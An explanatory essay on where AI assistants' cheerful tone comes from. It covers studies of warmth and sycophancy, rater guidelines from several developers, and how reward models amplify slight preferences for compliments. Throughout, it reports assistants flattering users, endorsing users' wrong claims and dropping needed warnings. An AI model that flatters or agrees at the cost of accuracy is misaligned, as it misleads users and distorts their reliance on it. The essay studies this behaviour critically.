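# The cheerful tone of AI assistants: where it comes from and what it conceals

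## What the cheerful tone is and the terms needed to study it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. Many of them greet the user, compliment the question, use exclamation marks and emojis, and finish by offering more help, whether the user asks for a birthday poem or about a drug dose. Linguists use the word "register" for a way of writing or speaking that belongs to a particular setting, and this upbeat style is a cheerful register. Researchers have begun to ask whether assistants that write this way make more mistakes, express less uncertainty, or lead people to rely on them too much.

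Take the question "What is the capital of Malawi?" All three answers below give the same fact.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Cheerful | Hi there! Great question! 😊 It makes total sense to want to know that. The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe! Shall we try another capital? |
| Neutral | The capital of Malawi is Lilongwe. |
| Cold | Lilongwe. |

The cheerful answer contains the usual markers of the register:

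- a greeting ("Hi there!")
- praise of the question or of the person asking it ("Great question!")
- exclamation marks, including one after a plain fact
- emojis
- validation, meaning a remark that the user's feelings or wishes are reasonable ("It makes total sense")
- a closing offer of more help or more conversation

A style ablation is an experiment that adds or removes features of tone while keeping the content the same, as far as the experimenter can manage. This is hard because changing the tone can also change the content. *HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) uses the same question to illustrate increasingly human-like answers, and the most human-like is "Happy to help! I'm pretty sure it's Lilongwe." That answer adds doubt as well as cheer, so a reader who trusted it less might be reacting to either.

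"Cold" in such experiments means plain, not rude. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, had a model rewrite answers in a cold style by cutting reassurance, exclamation marks and the word "we" while keeping every fact. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, left out a hostile condition because commercial assistants do not behave that way. Both studies therefore compared a friendly assistant with a matter-of-fact one, and their results do not show what an unpleasant one would do.

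### Four things that are easy to confuse

Cheerfulness often occurs alongside warmth, sycophancy and confidence, and people writing about assistants tend to treat them as interchangeable. Warmth is how strongly the wording leads a reader to infer friendliness and good intent. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user in ways that sacrifice accuracy or candour. Expressed confidence is how sure the wording sounds. Suppose a student has failed a geography quiz by one mark after giving Blantyre as the capital of Malawi, feels miserable about it, and still insists that Blantyre is right. Each reply below has only one of the four qualities.

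| Quality present | Reply |
|---|---|
| Cheerfulness | Hi! It might be Lilongwe! 🎉 Ready for another question? |
| Warmth | I'm sorry, missing it by one mark hurts. I think the answer may be Lilongwe. |
| Sycophancy | Perhaps it is Blantyre, as you wrote. |
| Expressed confidence | The capital is certainly Lilongwe. |

The party emoji is upbeat, but it doesn't address the student's disappointment, and few readers would infer good will from it. The sympathetic reply has no exclamation mark. This difference matters when interpreting the best-known experiment in the area. In their instructions for warm answers, Ibrahim and colleagues asked for empathy, reassurance and an informal style, but forbade emojis and any greeting that the user had not offered first. Some of the resulting models' answers still contained exclamation marks, but the experiment is mainly about warmth, and applying its results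 to a bubbly assistant requires a further inference.

Cheerfulness concerns how an assistant writes, while sycophancy concerns what it asserts. Sun and Wang based their experiment on this distinction, varying an agent's "demeanor" (complimentary or neutral) separately from its "stance" (shifting towards the user's opinion or staying balanced) in conversations about self-driving cars. When a user worried about safety, the neutral, balanced agent mentioned benefits as well as risks, while the complimentary, shifting agent called the worry thoughtful and the user responsible.

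Praise falls on both sides of that line because it is a marker of the register and also makes a claim about the user that can be false. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, point out that a model can disagree with someone while praising them too much, or agree without praising at all. They judge praise by its recipient, so "Great job" suits a five-year-old who has solved a simple sum but is excessive for an engineer who has done the same. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) instead counts exaggerated praise of the user ("You are fantastic") as sycophantic whether or not the user's claim is correct, and uses a separate label for replies that endorse a wrong claim. Judging praise by its recipient is more useful for studying tone because it allows for earned praise. It also fits the caution in *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) that politeness can look like sycophancy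 while doing no harm and often some good.

Epistemic markers are words or phrases that signal how sure a speaker is, such as "I'm certain" or "perhaps". A flat statement with no marker usually sounds confident too, so counting markers can miss some of the ways an assistant sounds confident.

### Warmth and competence

Social psychology has a standard account of why tone affects how people judge a speaker. The stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske and colleagues proposed in 2002, holds that people judge individuals and groups mainly on warmth (whether they mean well) and competence (whether they can do what they intend). According to *The neural representation of stereotype content*, people infer warmth from whether others cooperate or compete with them, and competence from status, power and resources. People can judge a group high on one dimension and low on the other. *Ambivalent Stereotypes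 and Persuasion* gives the examples of housewives, who are stereotyped as warm but not competent, and lawyers, who are stereotyped as competent but not warm.

A later paper, *Extracting the Evaluations of Stereotypes*, further divides warmth into morality (honest, sincere, trustworthy) and sociability (open, friendly, likeable), and reports that morality has the stronger influence on impressions. A greeting or an emoji is a sign of sociability but not of honesty. Yet *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), in the version published in *Nature*, uses a definition of warmth that covers trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability together. If a friendly manner makes people believe an assistant more, this may be because they take sociability as a sign of honesty.

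A friendly manner may also make an assistant seem less competent. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models to be friendly and compared the replies with neutral ones of about the same length. Another language model judged the friendly replies in everyday conversation less professional for six of the eight. With one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the friendly reply won only 37.6% of 500 comparisons on professionalism, where 50% would mean no difference. Because the judge was not human and professionalism is related to competence but not the same, the result is only a hint about how human readers would respond.

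### How an assistant is made

Developers build an assistant in stages, and tone can enter at any of them. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, which lets it continue almost any kind of writing. In fine-tuning, the network is trained further to imitate good answers that people or other models have written to sample requests. The developer then gathers preference data by showing raters two answers to the same prompt and recording which they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers. In reinforcement learning, the assistant produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some developers skip the reward model and train on the preference pairs directly. Finally, the company writes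 a system prompt, which is text placed before each conversation to tell the model how to behave. The assistant can become more cheerful if writers begin sample answers with "Sure!", if raters prefer friendly answers, or if the system prompt includes an instruction to be enthusiastic.

Lambert shows one model's answer to a question before and after preference training in *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to a textbook on this kind of training. The earlier answer is four paragraphs of plain prose. The later one gives similar information at greater length, with numbered points, bold labels and headings, but no greeting or exclamation marks. The example shows that preference training can change an answer's style without changing most of its information. Here the answer became longer and more structured, so a claim that training also makes answers more cheerful needs separate evidence.

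### Calibration and reliance

Calibration is the match between confidence and the rate of being right. If an assistant says it is 80% sure of each of a hundred answers and about 80 are correct, its stated confidence is well calibrated. Users' trust is well calibrated when they trust the assistant more on questions where it is more often right. Reliance means acting on an answer, which is different from telling a researcher that one trusts it. Overreliance is accepting answers that are wrong, and underreliance is rejecting answers that are right. Both can occur even when a user's acceptance rate equals the assistant's accuracy. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 questions right and a user accepts 80 of its answers, 65 of them right and 15 wrong. The user has then also rejected 15 right answers. If a cheerful tone simply made people accept more answers of every kind, it would increase overreliance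 and reduce underreliance, so an experiment that measured only one would miss the effect on the other.

### Measuring tone

The easiest method is to count markers. Gizmodo reported that *The Washington Post* obtained 47,000 ChatGPT conversations through the Internet Archive and found that the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Around 17,500 replies began by affirming what the user had said, with words such as "correct". Anyone can repeat a count like this, but it doesn't show whether the agreement was deserved. Users are often right, so a ten-to-one ratio would be alarming only if many of the affirmations were wrong.

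Human raters can take context into account and recognise excessive praise, but they disagree about where it begins. Vennemeyer and colleagues asked two schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, to mark replies that praised the user too much. The teachers' agreement with each other was 0.58 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between the teachers and the researchers averaged only 0.45.

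Model-based scores handle far more text. One family, which includes the HumT and SocioT scores of Cheng and colleagues, uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to a text after phrases such as "The friend said" and "The stranger said". Another asks a language model to judge. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, show an AI judge two answers to the same prompt and ask which displays a trait more, for example which is friendlier. They then compute

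strength = κ × relevance,

where relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picks one answer over the other, and κ is a version of Cohen's kappa for how often that pick is the model under study. Suppose the judge sees a difference in 80 of 100 pairs and finds the model friendlier in 60 of those 80. Agreement is 0.75 where chance would give 0.5, so κ is (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and the strength is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The figure is relative. It places a model against the others in the comparison, and if all of them were gushing, a gushing model would score near zero.

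A simple measure of excessive praise can be more accurate than an elaborate one. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested several measures against human judgements. They scored each, in effect, by how often it ranked an excessive reply above an acceptable one, so guessing would score 0.5. A GPT-5.4 judge given the whole conversation scored 0.70. Adding up the praise in the reply, sentence by sentence, scored 0.85, and subtracting the praise justified by the user's work and expected ability raised the score to 0.92.

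A researcher who tells a model to be friendly probably changes several other things about its answers too, whichever measure of tone they use. Cho and colleagues tested 13 common style instructions, including "friendly", "helpful" and "expert", and found that asking for one style changed the judged strength of another by an average of 16.6 percentage points.

### Complaints, and differences between products

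Users call an assistant's excessive praise "glazing". TechRadar's *ChatGPT isn’t just hyping you up* describes complaints about replies such as "That's such a wonderful insight!" to ordinary messages. The complaints grew after an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, which OpenAI soon withdrew. Some people liked the tone, and one told the site that it was like having a "bestie". In the *Irish Times* column *I’ve told AI countless times to quit that servile tone*, Eastwood (2026) objects that asking for a different manner only brings more grovelling. Others still found ChatGPT's flattery as bad as ever in 2026, though TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes five tests that left its reporter with a different impression.

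Part of the disagreement may come from people using different products, or different versions of one product. Findeis and colleagues show several models correctly explaining what HTTP stands for. GPT-5.5 answers briefly, while a Claude model and a Mistral model write more engagingly, with more bold type and emojis. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured one marker of the tone, excessive praise, and found it in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. All four models answered the same invented users, so the comparison is fair, but the percentages depend on that mix of users and tasks and don't show how often people meet such praise in daily use.

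## What human raters and writers are told about tone

Some of these differences between products may come from the people who write and rate training answers. Developers usually hire them through contracting firms and give them written instructions that set priorities, give examples and cover awkward cases. If the instructions call for an upbeat tone, the assistant will probably learn one. If they leave tone out, raters follow their own taste, but they can only choose among the tones in the candidate answers.

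### Published instructions from 2022 and 2023

About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked outputs for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The instructions printed in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) told them to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless. Helpful outputs used clear language and avoided "overly long or rambling answers". Harmlessness included "Treating other humans with kindness, respect and consideration". The printed instructions don't mention friendliness or enthusiasm. The closest they come is a rule for borderline cases, which had contractors ask which output they would rather receive from "a customer assistant who is trying to help you". Many people would picture someone with a pleasant manner, so the rule could favour cheerful answers without mentioning tone.

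The only remark on hedging in the instructions concerns a loaded question, "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" OpenAI told contractors that the answer should reject the premise rather than say "It's not totally clear." That is sound advice, since Clinton has never been to jail and expressing doubt would mislead. But the instructions include no example of a question that calls for doubt.

The printed rules also come from the final evaluation of the models, where OpenAI ranked truth and harmlessness above helpfulness. For labelling the training data, OpenAI told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first. So the best-known rater instructions in the field differ on the most important point from the ones used to train the model.

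The contractors' own sample answers left little room for greetings and closing offers. For the 12,845 prompts that contractors wrote, the median answer was 18 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Friendliness more likely came from customers' prompts. One sample prompt describes an assistant that is "helpful, creative, clever, and very friendly", and then has the user mention feeling down. A contractor who followed that user's intention would have to reward a friendly reply, even if OpenAI's rules didn't ask for one.

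Anthropic gave its raters even less guidance. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. The researchers largely let them "use their own intuitions" about what helpfulness meant, and told them that "lying isn't helpful". Researchers and workers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers did not expect workers to check facts much, and workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

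The resulting model could be very warm. When a user said they felt depressed and asked what to do, it recommended therapy, sleep and exercise, then added, "I truly care about you and want to see you happy and healthy." The researchers generated 17 answers to each prompt and printed the one their preference model ranked in the middle, so this answer was not hand-picked to flatter the model. Other answers in the same set are flat, including a reply to a request to flirt, in which the model apologised and called itself "just an AI assistant".

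The raters' taste may explain the warm reply, but the candidate answers already had a tone before anyone rated them. At the start of the project, the only model available was one that Anthropic had trained to behave as if it were reading a long prompt of sample dialogues. That prompt was 4,600 words long in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), and whoever wrote its dialogues also influenced the assistant's manner.

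DeepMind took the opposite approach with Sparrow, a research assistant that could search the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) lists 23 rules for Sparrow, none of which requires friendliness. Several forbid hostility, such as insults and threats. Others forbid shows of personal closeness, including "Do not build a relationship to the user" and a ban on claiming feelings or opinions. The researchers included these because they thought treating a system as human could lead to overreliance. Anthropic's "I truly care about you" would have broken these rules. Another rule requires Sparrow to suggest seeing a doctor when someone wants medical advice.

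The ban on claiming feelings was hard to enforce. Across 4,302 ratings of conversations with various models, many of them attempts to provoke a violation, raters found that the model had broken it 41% of the time, the highest rate for any rule. Sparrow's raters also used their own judgement to pick the best of several replies. DeepMind trained separate reward models on the two kinds of rating and added their scores, so a cheerful reply that broke no rule could still win on preference.

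Sparrow's prompt describes it as "respectful, polite and inclusive", and the sample conversations that follow vary in tone. The reply to a question about the colour of the sky is "Blue.", while the reply to a question about how clever Sparrow is reads "I'm a genius, and I can figure out pretty much anything!" An answer about a particle collider includes the hedge "If I understand correctly". A model that continues from these samples can copy their exclamation marks, which no rule requires.

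These projects also differed in whom the rated replies addressed. Anthropic's crowdworkers had written the messages themselves, so any praise in the reply was praise of the rater. InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged replies to other people, because customers had supplied 26,584 of the 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model. In Sparrow's preference task, a model wrote both the user's side and the replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert notes that it is an open question whether the same person should write the prompt and rate the answer, given the danger of sycophancy. If flattery works best on the person who receives it, Anthropic's ratings were the most exposed to it, but none of these projects tested that.

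Among the early projects, only OpenAssistant, a volunteer effort to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, gave raters firm instructions to reward caution. Its guidelines, which appear in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), told volunteers to "Penalize replies that fail to provide adequate warnings or caveats" and to rank an admission of not knowing below a correct answer but above a wrong one. Volunteers also scored replies from rude to polite and from serious to humorous, but neither scale appears in the ranking rules, which put factual accuracy and helpfulness "first and foremost".

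### Project Mint and the rules against preaching

Two years later, contractors for Google were working under rules with the opposite aim. Business Insider's *Is your chatbot judging you?* (2025) describes leaked training documents from Outlier, a platform owned by the data-labelling company Scale AI, and from Alignerr, another labelling firm. Freelancers on projects for Google and Meta had instructions to find, flag and sometimes rewrite "preachy" replies. Five sets of documents included such guidelines. The word "preach" occurs 123 times in the documents for one Google project, codenamed Mint.

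Under Mint's definition, a reply is preachy if it "nudges/urges the user to change their point of view", assumes the user means harm, judges the user, or pushes an opinion the user did not ask for. Contractors rated replies on a scale whose lowest point was "very preachy, judgemental, or assumes bad intent". Examples of preachy wording included "It is important to remember…" and "I urge you to…", along with long explanations of why the assistant could not answer.

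In one sample prompt, the user asked whether it is worse to be homeless or to get the wrong sandwich. A reply objecting that this "is not an appropriate comparison" was marked as preachy in the guidelines. The label seems fair, because the question is tasteless but easy to answer, and the reply scolds the user without answering it. Anthropic's system prompt for its assistant Claude at the time similarly discouraged explaining refusals, on the ground that explanations come across as "preachy and annoying".

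### Whether companies asked for cheerfulness

The reported material from Mint includes no instruction to be cheerful. The plain answer "Being homeless is far worse" meets none of the four parts of the definition of preachy, and it can pass without a greeting or exclamation mark. According to Business Insider, the Mint documents labelled one of their sample answers "neutral", which also suggests that the intended tone was well short of bubbly. Malihe Alikhani, an AI researcher at Northeastern University, told the reporters that bots built to avoid sounding judgemental can seem supportive "in a very flattened, affectless way", which is nearly the opposite of cheerful.

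*ProSocialAlign* (2025), a research paper, defines a non-judgemental attitude and empathy separately in its instructions to participants. A non-judgemental assistant avoids blame and stays "respectful and neutral", as in "Let's look at this calmly." An empathetic assistant recognises and validates the user's feelings. A developer could ask for the first without the second. Neither of the paper's examples is cheerful.

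A rule against preaching could make an assistant more cheerful. Suppose a rater has three candidate replies, one disapproving, one plain and one bubbly. Mint's rule eliminates the disapproving reply but does not distinguish between the other two. If the rater slightly prefers the bubbly one, it wins, and a writer who wants to avoid sounding stern has a reason to add a friendly line. Cheerfulness would then be a safe choice even though nobody had ordered it. This explanation fits the published details of Mint better than the idea that Google demanded an upbeat tone, but it is an inference, and the reports include no ratings to check it against. Business Insider writes that companies hope friendlier bots will increase engagement, but this is the reporters' account of the motive. Meta declined to comment, and Google, Scale AI and Alignerr did not respond.

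Meta's projects come closer to an outright request for cheer. BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged* relays a Business Insider report on guidelines from Alignerr, a contracting firm, for chatbots that message users first. The guidelines include a sample message from a persona called "The Maestro of Movie Magic" as a model of what the chatbot might send. It opens with "I hope you're having a harmonious day!", asks about film soundtracks and closes with "I'll be happy to help!"

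Another Meta project dealt with voice. *New Documents Expose Meta's Complex AI Filters for Sensitive Content* (Asim BN, 2025) describes instructions to make recordings in playful or emotional tones, with prompts that had the AI speak like a wizard or an excited student. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) adds that Meta's exposed files included labelled audio clips and "expressiveness standards". It does not report what those standards required, and an expressive voice can be sad or sarcastic as well as cheerful. The same leak revealed at least ten projects for Elon Musk's company xAI. One, Project Xylophone, had 700 prompts meant to improve conversation on a wide range of topics, but the report does not describe the tone xAI wanted.

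The only clear requests for cheer in the leaked material concern personas and voice acting, where a contractor is playing a part, so they are weak evidence about the instructions behind a text assistant's ordinary answers.

### What a ban on cautionary phrases can remove

"It is important to remember" often introduces a platitude that most readers would not miss, but it can also introduce a fact the reader needs. Suppose someone with a cold asks how much paracetamol they can take, and the assistant gives the correct dose, then ends in one of these ways.

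| Ending | Uses a phrase that Mint lists as preachy | Keeps the warning |
|---|---|---|
| It is important to remember that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol. | Yes | Yes |
| Many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, so count those doses too. | No | Yes |
| Hope you feel better soon! | No | No |

The second ending is the best, and nothing in Mint's definition counts against it, because it informs the user without judging them. A careful rater would probably pass the first ending for the same reason. But a contractor working quickly from a list of phrases may mark it down, and a scale that measures only preachiness gives the second and third endings the same score. Deleting a warning is also easier than rewriting it. Whether the warning stays then depends on a separate rating for completeness or safety, such as OpenAssistant's penalty for missing caveats. Business Insider does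 not report whether Mint had such a rating or how many warnings, if any, its contractors removed.

The same problem arises with refusals. Mint marked down long explanations of why the assistant could not answer, whereas the definition of truthfulness in *ProSocialAlign* includes explaining why something cannot be done and showing "uncertainty when needed". A short reason would satisfy both. But if raters penalise any explanation, the user learns that the assistant has refused but not whether the request was dangerous, outside its abilities or misunderstood. Researchers have also measured a dislike of uncertain wording in raters who had no such instructions, and rules of this kind add to it.

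*ProSocialAlign* shows its participants profiles that divide 100% among five behaviours, including truthfulness and empathy, to indicate how strongly the assistant should display each. A profile with more empathy must therefore have less of another behaviour, which may be truthfulness. This trade-off comes from the percentages and need not exist in the writing, since the sympathetic reply about the geography quiz still gives the correct capital.

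### Tone without a human rater

Developers increasingly use models for work that contractors once did, such as rating responses, with written principles to guide them. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic used a model's feedback to make its assistant less harmful. But that assistant had already been trained on human judgements of helpfulness, collected as in Anthropic's earlier work. If the crowdworkers rewarded a warm manner, the assistant had learned it before the written principles were applied.

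A model that rates replies need not reward tone. For multiple-choice questions, *HRLAIF* (2024) instructs a model to extract the option each reply chose, and the researchers then compare it with the correct option, so opening with "Great question!" doesn't improve the score at that step. The model later examines the reasoning, and a pleasant style might still influence it there. Most everyday requests, such as a birthday poem or advice about a quarrel, have no answer key, so the judgement depends on the wording of the instructions and the tendencies of the judging model.

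The clearest written request for a positive tone comes from instructions to a model. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open language model developed in Switzerland, prints the system prompts the developers used to generate answers for alignment training. For each prompt, they picked truthfulness, helpfulness or honesty at random and then drew an instruction from the matching list. Some instructions call only for accurate and relevant information, but others call for content that is "positive, interesting, and engaging", for "meaningful and exciting content", or for "the perfect blend of accuracy, positivity, and intrigue".

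That last phrase gives positivity the same weight as accuracy. When a treatment rarely works, a model following the instruction has to look for something upbeat to say, and a later model may learn from the result without any contractor's taste being involved. It is harder to say how much of the positive wording reached the finished Apertus model, because only some of the answers came from prompts like these and later training could have favoured the plainer ones.

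Character training gives the developer more direct control over an assistant's manner. The developer describes the personality it wants, has a model write conversations that fit the description, and trains the assistant on them. A description emphasising curiosity and candour should produce a different tone from one emphasising cheerfulness. Companies now treat this as a design decision. The Guardian contrasted an assistant that "gushes" about loving humanity with one that "spews sarcasm", and reported that developers from the United States to China were wrestling with how to shape such characters. Fortune reported in January 2026 that Anthropic had rewritten Claude's guiding principles, and OpenAI publishes a description of intended behaviour, the Model Spec. Published principles show what a company wants, but an assistant learns its greetings and compliments from the training conversations,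 which companies rarely release.

Tone can also pass from one company's chatbot to another's when a developer collects questions, has an existing chatbot answer them, and fine-tunes a new model on the answers. Fine-tuning trains the new model to reproduce "Great question!" just as it trains it to reproduce the fact that follows. If the older chatbot opens a third of its answers with a compliment, the new model will tend to do the same, even though nobody at the second company chose this.

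OpenAssistant shows how hard it is to keep ChatGPT's writing out of training data. Its organisers banned contributors who pasted in ChatGPT's answers and deleted messages with giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model". Filtering for those phrases catches a chatbot describing itself but misses one that merely begins with "Certainly!" And according to *OpenAssistant Conversations*, the project still trained one of its own models on a mix of 29,899 examples from the volunteers and 16,963 from Vicuna, a dataset of conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT. Any effect on cheerfulness would depend on how cheerful those conversations were, which would have to be measured separately.

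Reusing a scoring model can also spread a preference for a particular tone. Lambert writes that many newcomers skip human data and use feedback from a model or a ready-made reward model. Two assistants trained on entirely different text could then drift towards the same tone because the same model rewarded it in both.

### How little is public

This evidence comes from a small set of documents, and the most detailed published ones are several years old. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The balance between human and model feedback in the latest assistants is also unknown.

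Official disclosures add little. Meta says the labels on its training data "might show things like sentiment, topic, safety, relevance", image captions or human ratings, but it doesn't say what the raters were looking for. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which grades developers on openness, gave xAI zero on a question about how it acquires data, including through human annotation. Its *xAI Transparency Report* records that the company provided no information.

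Much of the rest has come out through leaks. Futurism describes safety guidelines that the magazine *Inc.* uncovered from Surge AI, whose contractors help train models such as Claude. Reuters obtained more than 200 pages of Meta's standards for acceptable chatbot behaviour. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called such documents some of the best documentation of how these systems can be expected to behave, and asked the companies to publish more. Lambert reports, however, that data vendors' default terms often forbid buyers to release what they have bought, so a developer might have to renegotiate before opening its preference data to inspection.

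## How reward models amplify a slight preference for cheerfulness

Raters may like a friendly opening a little more than a plain one, even when their instructions don't tell them to reward it and most would accept either answer. Training can amplify this weak preference, because a small difference in the reward model's scores can make one kind of answer several times more common.

### From votes to scores

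Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Each answer has a score, r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives A an even chance of winning, a gap of 1 gives it a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. During training, the developer feeds the network pairs that raters have judged and adjusts it until the formula gives their choices a high probability.

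The formula also works in reverse. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in whether they open with "Great question!", and choose the one with the compliment 55 times out of 100. The gap is then ln(55/45), or about 0.2. This doesn't measure how strongly raters feel, because the reward model would learn the same gap whether every rater was nearly indifferent or 55% loved the compliment and 45% couldn't stand it.

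### From scores to habits

A model that training pushes only towards higher scores can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, so that training maximises

average reward − β × drift

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's new answer probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes drift. When β is low, training can change the model's behavior with little penalty.

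This problem has an exact solution. Making an answer more likely pays off until the extra drift costs as much as the extra reward is worth. That cost is β times the logarithm of the answer's new probability divided by its old one, plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Setting the cost equal to the reward and solving for the new probability gives

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

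where ∝ means "proportional to", since the new probabilities must add up to 1. A small gap in reward can have a large effect because the formula divides it by β, which is often far below 1, and then puts the result in an exponent.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers opened with "Great question!" before training, which is odds of 1 to 9. With a gap of 0.2 and β = 0.1, training multiplies those odds by e^2, or about 7.4. The new odds are 7.4 to 9, so about 45% of answers open with the compliment. If β is 0.05, the multiplier is e^4, or about 55, and the share rises to about 86%.

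The same calculation for other splits among the raters gives these shares after training, always starting from 10%:

| Choices for and against the compliment | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 to 55 | 8% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 50 to 50 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 52 to 48 | 11% | 20% | 36% |
| 55 to 45 | 12% | 45% | 86% |
| 60 to 40 | 14% | 86% | over 99% |

In the top row, a slight preference against the compliment nearly eliminates it. The procedure therefore exaggerates whatever gap the reward model has learned, in either direction, and does not inherently favor cheerfulness. It also underrepresents minority preferences. In the 55-to-45 case, 45% of choices went against the compliment, but at β = 0.05 only 14% of answers leave it out.

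These figures assume that the reward model learns the raters' preference exactly and adds the same 0.2 whatever follows the compliment. They also assume that training reaches the optimum. In practice it usually stops earlier, which makes the change smaller. The value of β means little by itself, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

In real training, a reward model learns from a limited and noisy set of choices, so it may exaggerate the raters' preference, shrink it or reverse it. Compliments also tend to occur alongside other features, such as greater length, and the reward model may score compliments highly when raters actually preferred those features. An opening that the assistant never produces can't become more common, because multiplying a probability of zero by any factor still gives zero.

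### Whether people prefer cheerful answers

Votes from ordinary users suggest that a 55-to-45 preference is realistic for exclamation marks, one marker of cheerfulness. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined 49,865 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Exclamation marks appeared in 18.5% of the winning answers and 15.8% of the losing ones. If the two answers in a pair used exclamation marks independently of each other, the answer with them won about 55% of the pairs in which only one had any. The researchers also found that people slightly favoured an affirmative tone, but not emojis.

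However, the winning answers were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160. A text that is 20% longer has more room for an exclamation mark, so length alone could explain the difference. The votes are therefore consistent with a slight preference for cheerfulness but don't establish one. Leaderboards now try to correct for differences in length.

Cheng and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion with HumT, their score for human-like tone. They use GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate how probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" and how probable it is after "It said". The score is the logarithm of the ratio:

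HumT(text) = log [P(text after "He said" or "She said") / P(text after "It said")]

"Hello!" scores above zero because GPT-2 was trained on text in which people say hello far more often than things do. A string of computer code scores below zero. The score covers only the first 300 characters of a text and is averaged over 100 runs to reduce noise.

SocioT works the same way with other phrases. To measure warmth, it compares a text's probability after "The friend said" with its probability after "The stranger said". It also uses "lover", "mentor" and "idol" as warm speakers, and "enemy", "examiner" and "dictator" as cold ones. Other sets of phrases measure social closeness, status and femininity. To check the measures, four student annotators each labelled 600 texts. They agreed well about which texts sounded human and moderately about which sounded warm, and the texts they gave each label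 scored higher on the matching measure on average.

Cheng and colleagues then applied HumT to more than 400,000 examples from five sets of preference data. In all five, the preferred answers were less human-like than the rejected ones, by 4% in PRISM (ratings from about 1,500 people in 75 countries), 2% in another set and 1% in the remaining three. These percentages compare the ratios whose logarithms are the HumT scores. In PRISM the average score was 0.08 for rejected answers and 0.04 for preferred ones, which corresponds to ratios of 1.08 and 1.04. In conversations that consisted of greetings, the preferred answers were 3% more human-like, but that difference was not statistically significant.

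One of the five sets also came from Chatbot Arena, so voters on the same site seem to have favoured exclamation marks and rejected a human-like tone. These findings are compatible because HumT doesn't measure cheerfulness. Its correlation with the SocioT warmth score is 0.45, so warmth accounts for only about a fifth of its variation. Preferred and rejected answers differed in warmth by about 1% in PRISM and by less than half a percent in the other sets. A long, well-organised answer with one exclamation mark could easily win votes and still score low on HumT. HumT also scores only the first 300 characters, so it misses the closing offers of most long answers.

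Many of the human-like answers in the data were also worse answers. In one published pair, the rejected model replied "No problem, I can help you with that!" to a programming question, while the preferred model explained what to do. In another, the rejected model gave its age as 30, and the preferred model said it was an AI. A voter could reject both replies without minding a friendly tone. The finding does count against the assumption Cheng and colleagues set out to test, that people want assistants to sound as human as possible. But it doesn't show that voters penalize an opening like "Great question!" when a good answer follows.

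People are almost evenly split in experiments that keep the answers closer in content. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a model to sound less human and asked participants to compare its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. The less human version won 40% of the comparisons and the original 36%, a difference that could easily be chance. Some participants liked the original because it was "friendly" and "personable", and others found it "too friendly". The content still differed slightly, since the less human answers left out pleasantries and included more information.

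Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran a tighter test in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing one with the original, because GPT-4o's habits affect both. One of the five features was sycophancy, and the sample sycophantic rewrite begins "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Three people judged each of 100 sycophancy pairs, and they preferred the flattering version about half the time.

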